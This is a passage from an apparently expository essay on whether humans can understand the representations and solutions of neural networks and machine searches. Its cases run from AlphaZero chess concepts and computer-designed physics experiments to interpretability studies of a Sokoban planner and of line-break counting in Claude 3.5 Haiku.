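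To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and counted only similarity above the level usually found in shuffled data. In tests of 204 pairs of models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall geometry, but left it near 0.85 on the measure of shared neighbours. The researchers conclude that as models improve, their representations increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in how close those items are.

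Even the finding of shared neighbours depends on how many items are tested. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number from 1,024 to millions while still comparing only a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours (k). Agreement between vision and language models fell, while agreement between models of the same kind held steady. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that scale at least partly explains the fall, because the nearest few items in a larger collection are much closer together. Among 1,024 pictures, a lighthouse's neighbours might be other buildings by the sea. Among millions, they might all be lighthouses at dusk, and few captions would distinguish one from another. When k was instead set to a hundredth of the items, agreement remained stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad groupings more than fine distinctions.

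Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models when the captions are clean and informative, although vision and language models were still much less similar to each other than models of the same kind were. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between ability and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

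Philosophers have a more basic objection, about how to determine what a representation stands for. Suppose a unit is active for horses and also for cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or dimly lit cow" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot settle such cases. Every picture in a test could have the same nearest neighbours in two networks' representations without the networks sharing a concept.

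### Whether agreement extends to people

Some evidence links networks' representations to people's. Huh and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, as does a simple calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at the same photographs. The models most similar to the brain were also the most similar to one another.

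This makes it less likely that networks and people divide up ordinary scenes in completely different ways, but agreement between networks doesn't show that they agree with people. Non-robust features are the clearest counterexample, because separately trained networks seem to share them and people don't notice them. Networks may agree partly because they share human data. Huh and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that researchers prefer designs that behave like people. They add that a system built for one narrow task may use shortcuts unlike anything in a general model.

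Networks with similar representations can also use different algorithms. The Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, but they add the numbers differently. A reader could use a high similarity score to decide where to start looking, but would still not know what the network does with the representations.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts and argue that people need new words for the machines' concepts. Calling a unit that responds to happy and sad reviews a "sentiment" unit encourages researchers to think it represents what people mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment-M", reminds them that the machine's concept may differ from the human one. New words are also short enough to use in sentences and to combine with other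 words.

They argue that larger models will not close the gap automatically, that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines that surpass people will widen the gap. They cite the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and say that nobody yet understands the general concept behind it. But a machine can surpass people by applying familiar concepts faster or more accurately, so better performance alone is weak evidence of new concepts.

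Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words if they write longer descriptions, but think these could be too cumbersome to use, as conversation would be if nobody had the word "house". A concept that people can learn from a long description is unfamiliar rather than alien. Hewitt and colleagues use "alien" more loosely when they describe some chess concepts that grandmasters learned from a program as "alien, but learnable".

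The researchers added three new words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A model stores each word as a list of numbers, and they trained the numbers for the new words while leaving every other weight unchanged. Two of the words taught the model human concepts, the length and the variety of its answers. The third, "good-M", was meant to teach people which answers Gemma scores highly. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and training adjusted the word's numbers until asking for a "good-M" answer made high-scoring answers more likely.

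When the researchers asked for "extremely good-M" answers, Gemma scored them only modestly higher on average (3.8 out of 5) than "extremely not good-M" ones (3.2). One "extremely good-M" recipe used rich, effusive language, and one request for an "extremely not good-M" answer produced a refusal. The researchers learned something about Gemma's taste, but they could already describe that taste in ordinary English. They report no test of whether other people could learn the word "good-M" and predict which answers Gemma would prefer.

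In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Gemma what new words added to its vocabulary meant. They tested each description by putting it in place of the new word and measuring whether the model's answers changed in the same way. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words produced on average 92% of the intended change and the descriptions 83%. The descriptions weren't always reliable. A word that made the model say "like" more often produced 103% of the intended change, but its description produced only 32%.

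Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma give single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one odd reply was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity.

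People would not have guessed that the models use "lack" to mean brevity, but they understand brevity and can learn this use of the word from a single sentence. The researchers also chose all seven concepts before training the words, so the experiment could not have discovered a concept that people did not already have. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) applies the method to controlling models, which is useful but mostly does not address the harder task of learning from them.

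### Telling an unfamiliar concept from an alien one

*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that most interpretability work focuses on concepts people readily understand, and that concepts which matter to a model but don't fit human categories remain underexplored. The lack of confirmed examples is therefore only weak evidence that such concepts are rare.

The best candidate for an alien concept would be a feature that a network depends on but that capable people fail to learn, even though they can learn an artificial concept that is made of familiar parts and takes just as long to describe. Before calling the feature alien, researchers would have to try describing it with other categories, as they did with the Othello board, in case it looks complicated only because they have described it badly.

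Researchers would also need a way to tell whether people had learned the concept. Volunteers who correctly judge how strongly the feature is present in new examples may only be sorting them by habit, without understanding what they have in common. If the volunteers can also predict what happens when someone changes the feature or combines it with another, the concept was only unfamiliar.

Researchers could begin with the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that Ilyas and colleagues have published. Volunteers could study the randomly labelled pictures and then guess the labels of others from the same set. What the pictures visibly show would hardly help, so they would get about 10% right by guessing. If practice and image-processing software enabled them to do much better, and they could say what they were looking for, the patterns would no longer be a good example of something beyond human understanding.

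## Whether experts come to recognise solutions that machines found

For decades, engineers, physicists and game players have studied solutions that computers found and no person had thought of. They know the subject well and can see every part of such a solution, so these cases show how often experts recognise an unfamiliar solution and how long it takes them.

A solution found by a machine is stronger evidence about neural networks when the search method resembles the way networks are trained. Gradient-based search improves a design in much the same way as gradient descent trains a network. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for good results, such as winning a game, and often uses gradient descent to adjust a network inside the program. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of designs and keeps the better ones, so evolved designs are the weakest evidence about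 trained networks.

### Detector designs that looked like a mess

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. The two LIGO detectors in the United States each measure them with laser beams that travel along two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, researchers have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different detector layouts in 60 years.

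*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for detector layouts that would be more sensitive in four frequency ranges, including the range expected from exploding stars. The search started with a grid of cells, each containing a beamsplitter (a partly reflecting mirror that divides a beam) surrounded by four other mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so different settings can turn the grid into many different layouts, including LIGO's. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. A gradient-based program called Urania adjusted them, and a simulator calculated each design's sensitivity. As in grokking, long periods with little progress ended in sudden improvements.

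After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the researchers had found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector, even when they tuned Voyager for the same frequencies. The largest improvement in sensitivity was between 2.2 and 5.3 times, depending on the frequency range.

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, recalls that the AI's first designs were "really not comprehensible by people" and looked like "alien things or AI things". The team simplified them by removing every part that made little difference to the sensitivity. Even then, Adhikari says, he would have called the result ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The team took months to understand a three-kilometre ring that circulated the light before it reached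 the detector. They eventually realised that the design probably relied on a theory that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment.

Krenn and colleagues describe what seems to be the same trick in their design for the widest range of frequencies. It relies on the fact that light pushes on mirrors. The strength of a laser beam varies randomly, so the push varies too, and the mirror's movements can hide a gravitational wave. Let s be the signal, a the random variation in the beam's strength, and p the random variation in its phase (the timing of its waves). In simplified form, the reflected beam's phase contains

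s + p − Ka

where K measures how strongly the light disturbs the mirror. A detector that measures only the phase picks up the disturbance. But the reflected beam's strength still varies by a, so a detector that also measures K times the strength can cancel it:

(s + p − Ka) + Ka = s + p

The right mixture depends on the frequency, because K is larger at low frequencies. The extra three kilometres of optics supply a suitable mixture at each frequency. In the simulation, variations in the beam's strength had very little effect on the reading at any frequency, as the theory predicts. The computer's design also differs from the older scheme by sending a little light back into the arms, which makes it 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 hertz.

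A simulation also confirmed that the design for detecting exploding stars performs better because light can easily move its mirrors, which weigh only 10 grams. When the researchers gave the simulated mirrors infinite mass, so that light could not move them, the signal became about a thousand times weaker, while the noise fell only a little.

The team understood less of a third design, which detects what happens after two neutron stars merge. Krenn and colleagues call it the least intuitive of the three they explain. To simplify it, they accepted a version half as sensitive as the one the computer found, so their explanation leaves out something that mattered in the original. They published an online collection of all the designs that beat Voyager, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, and hope that other physicists will find new tricks in the rest.

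The evidence that these detectors would work comes from simulations, whose flaws a search can exploit. When the simulator checked too few frequencies, Urania produced useless designs that were sensitive at exactly those frequencies. The researchers also found that heat would cause unacceptable noise in their simplified designs, and had to optimise them again with longer distances between some mirrors.

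### A design that its discoverer thought was wrong

Another of Krenn's projects produced a design that physicists understood and built. Two photons (particles of light) are entangled if they share a single quantum state, even when they are far apart. In the early 1990s, Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never met, starting with two separate entangled pairs. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used a program called PyTheus to look for the best way to do this. PyTheus adjusts the numbers that describe an experiment until the experiment's predicted result matches the one requested.

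The answer looked nothing like Zeilinger's design, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". The new design was simpler than Zeilinger's and used ideas from multiphoton interference, a separate area of research. The team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it should work, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported building it successfully.

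Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that people usually need weeks to understand a computer-designed experiment. Krenn's group shortened this time with a program called Theseus, which represents each experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes every line the experiment doesn't need. Physicists can usually understand the results immediately. In one case they saw why a method for entangling the simplest quantum systems worked, which let them extend it to more complicated systems without another search.

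The improvement suggests that some machine-found solutions are hard to recognise because of the form they take. But Krenn and Champion go further, claiming that any machine solution to a problem people cannot solve must contain ideas that people can learn. That doesn't follow, because Wolfram's trained arrays solved their problems without any mechanism he could identify, and a search may succeed by combining thousands of small adjustments that have no idea in common.

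### A circuit that depended on its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit had to fit in 100 cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip. A setting of 1,800 bits determined which logic gates the cells acted as and how they connected to their neighbours. The circuit had no clock, and each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, so it needed some way to distinguish tones that repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) recalls that many people thought this was impossible.

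The algorithm started with 50 random strings of bits, tested each on the real chip for five seconds, and bred the next generation mostly from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as he could at constant values without affecting the result. Only 32 had to stay active, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells constant made the circuit fail badly. Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic effects.

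Later tests explained the unconnected cells fairly well. The cells are next to, or part of, the routes that carry signals between the main parts of the circuit, where small changes in delay affect the output. In a simulation, changing these delays had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

The tests also showed that the whole circuit becomes inactive within about 20 billionths of a second of the input going high. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output correctly indicates how long the input was high. Something in the chip must keep track of time while the circuit appears inactive. The engineers' best guess was that an unidentified part of the chip slowly gains or loses electric charge, but they could not confirm it. Neither a simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips worked.

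Thompson's circuit is only partly understood. The engineers knew how it turned a small effect into a reliable output, but not what the effect was. This was still enough to conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to start malfunctioning after a long period of normal operation, because it returns to the same logical state every time the input goes high.

The evolved circuit is a poor model of a neural network, partly because its 1,800 bits do not fully determine what it does. The same bits worked less well on another chip of the same type, and heating or cooling the chip changed which tones it could distinguish. A network's weights and layout determine its outputs, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Someone who has both therefore has the whole algorithm, even if they may not recognise it.

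### Moves and programs that experts had missed

Experts may still recognise a solution that they failed to find. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes routines found by a system called AlphaDev. According to Google DeepMind (2023), these routines improved on algorithms that scientists and engineers had refined for decades. But a short sorting routine can be traced by hand, like Massalin's four instructions for finding a number's sign, and tested on every possible order of its inputs. Overlooking AlphaDev's routines for so long does not show that people would have trouble understanding them.

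Experts cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol as superhuman more often than any other board-game move. AlphaGo had learned partly by reinforcement learning, and its task was to win. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won the game, but that is only weak evidence that a single move was good. Players can go through the rest of the game to see how the move helped, but understanding the general idea behind it would mean being able to find similar moves in other positions. Hewitt and colleagues say nobody yet understands that idea.

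### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best test of whether experts can learn a machine's general ideas comes from chess. AlphaZero combines a neural network trained by gradient descent with a search through possible future moves. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for ideas that people did not have.

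They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, which they represent by a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer. To find v, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into the worse one, v has to satisfy

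v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Among the lists that satisfy the inequality, the method picks one whose numbers are small in total, so most of them are zero. A list of all zeros would also qualify, so the search has to exclude it. The result measures something more common in the good plan than in the bad one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

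The researchers focused on ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training by choosing positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. Even so, most of the candidate ideas were useless, either because people already knew them or because they applied to only one position.

The researchers then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They collected positions in which the same v fitted AlphaZero's best plan, and chose as the student a version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. In the examples they report, 50 passes through a small set of positions brought the student to a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved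 much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced it more accurately than the same number of directions from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. But the test only compares games, so a concept could pass even if grandmasters understand it, since they may avoid it because it is too risky to play with a clock running.

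Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, different from the others', with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. They first tried to find the best move themselves, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

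| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This looks like a wasted move, but it led Black to advance a pawn that had been protecting the king. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The sacrifice gives White the better position if that pawn has advanced, but a losing one if it hasn't.

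The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. Players could follow AlphaZero's solutions once they saw them, and described one as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

The improvement is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, fell for 2 and stayed the same for 3. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Given those rises and falls, a standard error calculated across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.3, so the average gain is less certain than they report. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

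The study also had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think players this strong already look for them, but they didn't test this. They could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then given everyone the same final puzzles.

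It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned a concept or became better at a type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what their examples of one concept have in common. They loosely describe the concept as using threats against an opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, a description that combines ideas chess players already have. The players recognised individual solutions after seeing them played out, but nobody has given a precise account of the idea that connects them.

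How the researchers selected concepts further limits the conclusion. The grandmasters probably saw no ideas that were too difficult to learn from a small set of examples, because those would have failed the test with the student network. Ideas that another network could learn but people could not might still have passed. The five concepts on which scores did not rise could include such ideas, but four puzzles are far too few to tell. The study is therefore modest evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, and it provides little evidence of how many they could not learn.

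### Solutions that nobody published

None of these cases involves a solution that experts studied for years and could not understand at all. The nearest examples are the timing mechanism in Thompson's chip and the general idea behind move 37. Most of the designs in the Detector Zoo also lack a published explanation, but that may be because few people have looked for one.

Experts probably fail to understand machine-found solutions more often than this suggests, because researchers have little reason to publish a solution they can't make sense of. Krenn at first thought the entanglement design was a mistake, and a less persistent team might have thrown it away. Engineers can also restrict a search to familiar types of design, and then nobody finds out whether experts would have understood stranger ones. But published accounts may also leave out many easy successes, because a design that baffles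 its makers attracts more attention than one they understand immediately.

The Detector Zoo avoids some of this bias because Krenn and colleagues included every design that beat their baseline, whether or not they could explain it. But they chose the three designs they explained from the best performers. If physicists tried to explain a random sample of the others, their success rate would be a better estimate of how often experts can recognise what a gradient-based search finds.

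## How much of a larger network can be explained

Physicists made the designs in the Detector Zoo easier to understand by removing every part that made little difference. Researchers studying larger neural networks work in much the same way. They choose one behaviour, look for the parts that matter most for it, and try to explain those. How far the success with small networks carries over to large ones depends on how much this method leaves out.

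### A network that plans its moves

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target square. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, analysed a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, without being given a planning algorithm. The network earned points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and lost a tenth of a point for every step.

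Earlier work suggested that the network had learned a search algorithm on its own. It solved 4.7% more levels when researchers showed it the starting position ten times before letting it move. An ordinary search program also benefits from extra time, because it can examine more sequences of moves. Such a program needs a transition model, which gives the result of each move, and a value function, which scores how promising a plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for parts of the network that do these jobs.

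The network has 96 channels. Each channel is a grid of activations with one value for every square of the board, so a researcher can view it as a picture. Many of the channels correspond to a direction, and together they represent the network's plan. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the network will push a box to the right. If a box has to travel three squares right and then two down, the "right" channel is active on the first three squares of the route and the "down" channel on the next two.

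When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network holds the arrow for the second box in separate long-term channels until the first has passed. The arrow then moves to a short-term channel.

The network builds its plans in stages:

1. One set of weights draws short pieces of path, leading away from each box and back from each target.
2. Other weights lengthen every piece by one square at a time. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can go no further.
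3. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a path from growing through them.
4. If a path runs into a dead end, the negative value there spreads back along it, through the same weights that lengthened it, and erases it.
5. Where two directions compete for a square, each lowers the other's activation until only the stronger is left.

The first four stages resemble bidirectional search, a standard method that searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. The lengthening weights act as the transition model, and the strength of a path's activations acts as its value.

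Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. In one level, they made the negative values at a dead end positive. The network then tried to continue the path through the wall instead of abandoning it. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the weights between the competing channels, and both routes stayed active.

Another experiment showed that the network favours the path that reaches the target first, whatever its length, although its training penalised every step and so should have made it prefer the shortest. The researchers started it off with two unfinished paths to a target, one 13 squares long and one 7. When each path needed two more squares, the network chose the long one. When the long path needed three more squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. In normal play, the first path to reach the target is usually the shortest,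 because paths grow one square at a time.

The explanation also helped to repair a fault. The network can play on boards larger than those it trained on, but it fails beyond a certain size because the channel activations for a long path fade before the path's two ends meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve a zigzag level on boards up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before. A multiplier of 1.4 made the activations chaotic on one large board. A summary of the network's past behaviour would not have suggested which weights to change.

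In other ways the network is unlike a textbook program. It keeps no single record of the whole position, deals with each box separately, and has a different copy of the plan in each of its three layers. It spreads a plan's value over all the plan's squares instead of storing it as one score. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as "implementing familiar mechanisms in alien ways", using "alien" to mean unusual. Paths, walls and dead ends are ordinary concepts, and a programmer can follow the whole scheme once it is explained.

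### What the planner's explanation leaves out

The researchers call their work partial, and they could not label 21 of the channels. They describe these channels in one place as not very useful, but elsewhere say they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. To measure how much different channels contribute to long-term planning, they erased the information that one group of channels at a time had carried over from earlier moves. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37, which include the unlabelled ones, cut it by 10.5%.

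Some of the network's behaviour also has no explanation yet. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to a second, and then returns to the first to save steps, but nobody knows what triggers the switch. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change its plan for no apparent reason.

Even the labels are approximate, and one such as "combined path" describes only part of what a channel does. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 properties that people can name, such as where there are no walls, where the boxes stand and which way they will move. The average correlation was 0.66 for the channels that hold box paths and 0.48 for those that combine several directions. For the unlabelled channels it was 0.40, which is not much lower. The researchers regard these figures as lower limits, because their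 simple method ignores rejected plans and gradual changes in activation.

The planner is good evidence that gradient descent can produce an algorithm with recognisable parts for a task much more complex than clock arithmetic. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels, and most developed the same competition between directions, so the result was not an accident of one training run. By contrast, Wolfram's arrays solved their problem differently each time they were trained.

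But the researchers had advantages that they would not have with a language model. They knew the rules of the game and what a plan for it looks like, and the network's layout ties each activation to a square on the board, whereas a language model's layout does not tie its activations to parts of a problem in this way.

### Counting characters in a line

Many documents in a language model's training text have lines of limited width, so the model has to predict where each line ends. People can see how long a line is, but a model receives only a series of tokens, with nothing to mark how many characters each one contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

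In one example, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42, which leaves eight. The likely next text, "aluminum" with a space before it and a full stop after it, needs ten, so the right prediction is a line break. Any method has to count the characters so far, find the line width, work out how many characters remain, and compare that with the length of the next word.

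Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions of its activations, whereas a programmer would keep it in a single variable. Each of ten features is active along one stretch of the curve. For example, one is active when the count is between about 35 and 55, and another when it is between about 45 and 65. Usually two neighbouring features are active at once, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between them.

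A curve is a sensible compromise. If a single activation held the count, the value for 150 would have to be far larger than the value for 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but take up 150 dimensions. A twisting curve keeps all the values about the same size and still separates them fairly well.

Several attention heads produce the character count together. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, it multiplies the number of tokens by their average length of about four characters, and adjusts the result if recent tokens were longer or shorter than usual. Different heads cover different stretches of the line. No head counts accurately alone, but the sum of their outputs follows the curve. The mechanism looks like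 a collection of rules of thumb, and the researchers call it the most complicated one they studied.

### Rotating one curve against another

At the line breaks, the model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve. An attention head compares the two curves to detect whether the end of the current line is near.

An attention head takes one list of numbers from the current position and another from each earlier position. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results, and attends most to the position with the highest total. If both lists represent points on the same circle, the total is highest when the points coincide. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but a circle is enough to show the idea. Let i be the count so far, k the width, and θ the angle between neighbouring counts. If the head first rotates the count forward by e characters, the total is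 proportional to

cos(θ × (i + e − k))

This is highest when k − i = e, which means that exactly e characters remain.

Suppose 150 characters make a full circle, so each character is 2.4 degrees, and the head rotates the character count by eight characters, or 19.2 degrees. A count of 42 is at 100.8 degrees, and the rotation moves it to 120. A line width of 50 is also at 120 degrees, so the two match and the head attends strongly to the line break. The same rotation works for a count of 72 and a width of 80. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer instead of peaking near the end.

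One head isn't enough, because its response can be nearly the same at two different distances. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined hardly distinguished 5 remaining characters from 17, and they correctly predicted that there had to be others. The model uses about three heads at a time, each with a different rotation, and their combined output separates all the distances that matter.

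The last step, near the end of the network, is simpler. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie at right angles to each other, like the axes of a graph, and a straight boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

### Tests and an illusion

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the count, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else. They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" example with the average activations for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

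The researchers also used their explanation to find an unexpected error. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark where a new count should start in files that list changes to computer code. So the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, where it means nothing, and the model stopped reliably predicting the line break. They tried 180 pairs of characters in all. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly symbols used in code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break tended to affect the prediction more.

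This is better evidence than matching outputs. A textbook method for counting characters would also predict the right line breaks, but it would not predict that "@@" interferes with them.

A programmer would probably have written an algorithm with the same outline, since it consists of counting, subtracting and comparing. Hardly any programmer would subtract by rotating a six-dimensional curve, though this suits a network that can multiply lists of numbers and has to save space. A reader who knows some school geometry can follow the method once it is explained, so the concepts are at most unfamiliar.

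Recognising it without an explanation was harder. The researchers first trained probes for quantities they expected to find, but made little progress because, as with the Othello board, they were looking for the wrong thing. They had not thought to separate the count from the width, and they had assumed that each would lie along a straight line. An automatic method then picked out dozens of features that seemed to concern line breaks, but the researchers could not tell these features apart by reading texts that activated them. They had to test the features on text prepared with lines of known width.

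*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports the same difficulty in openly available models. Features in these models also respond to particular stretches of a line, but the labels that other AI systems write for them often fail to describe their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that AI agents could speed up such work by writing better labels. An agent would probably have to run experiments, as Gurnee and colleagues did, because people could not work out what the features do from examples of text alone either.

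Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model settles on a line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are likely. They were still struck by how clear the mechanism was, and think this may be because the model does the task so well. Tasks it does less reliably may be harder to explain.

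### What a tracing method covers

The line-break study took seven researchers and covered a single behaviour. The tracing method from *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic's researchers used to find Claude's two paths for addition, is much faster but leaves out more. According to Lindsey and colleagues, someone with practice can usually see the overall picture for one input within an hour or two.

One way to measure the loss is to run the method's substitute for the model on its own and count how often it predicts the same next token as the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, a substitute built from 10 million features matched a small 18-layer model's prediction on 50% of a varied set of inputs. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. On the other half of the inputs, small differences built up from layer to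 layer until the prediction changed.

To study one input, researchers correct these differences with error terms. If a layer's true output is 7 and the features account for 5, an error term supplies the missing 2. The corrected substitute then gives the same output as the original. This agreement is no evidence for the explanation, because the correction guarantees it. An error term also has no inputs in the diagram, so a reader can see that something contributed 2 but not where it came from or what it represents. An error term could therefore hide an important step even if the diagram looks connected from beginning to end.

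The method also copies the original model's attention, so a diagram shows which information moved from one position to another but not why the attention heads moved it. For some behaviours, this omits the main step. For example, the rotation that detects the end of a line works by controlling where a head attends, so Gurnee and colleagues had to analyse the heads separately.

The diagram is still too large to read, with up to millions of connections even for a short input, so researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other elements, and the diagram then explains 20% less of the behaviour. It still has hundreds of elements and tens of thousands of connections. A person then groups and labels the elements by hand.

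After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit", so it had evidently chosen its rhyme in advance. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The other half are hard to interpret, because either the model doesn't always plan ahead or the 30 million features in the substitute do not include the words it planned.

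Lindsey and colleagues conclude that accurately describing even a simple response seems to require an overwhelmingly large diagram. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate which part of a model, at a given size, best reproduces the whole model's output. In a variety of language models, however, a small part, mostly from early layers, could reproduce the most likely next tokens. Someone who only wants to explain a model's most likely answer might therefore be able to ignore most of the network. But even a small part may be hard to understand, as ARC's 432-parameter network shows. An explanation of the most likely tokens may also reveal little about the rare outputs that people often worry about most.

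### What the percentages measure

Researchers have attached numbers to all these explanations, but the numbers measure different things.

| Network and behaviour | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban planner | Channels with a label | 75 of 96 |
| Sokoban planner | Attempts to force a different move by editing the stored paths that succeeded | 88% |
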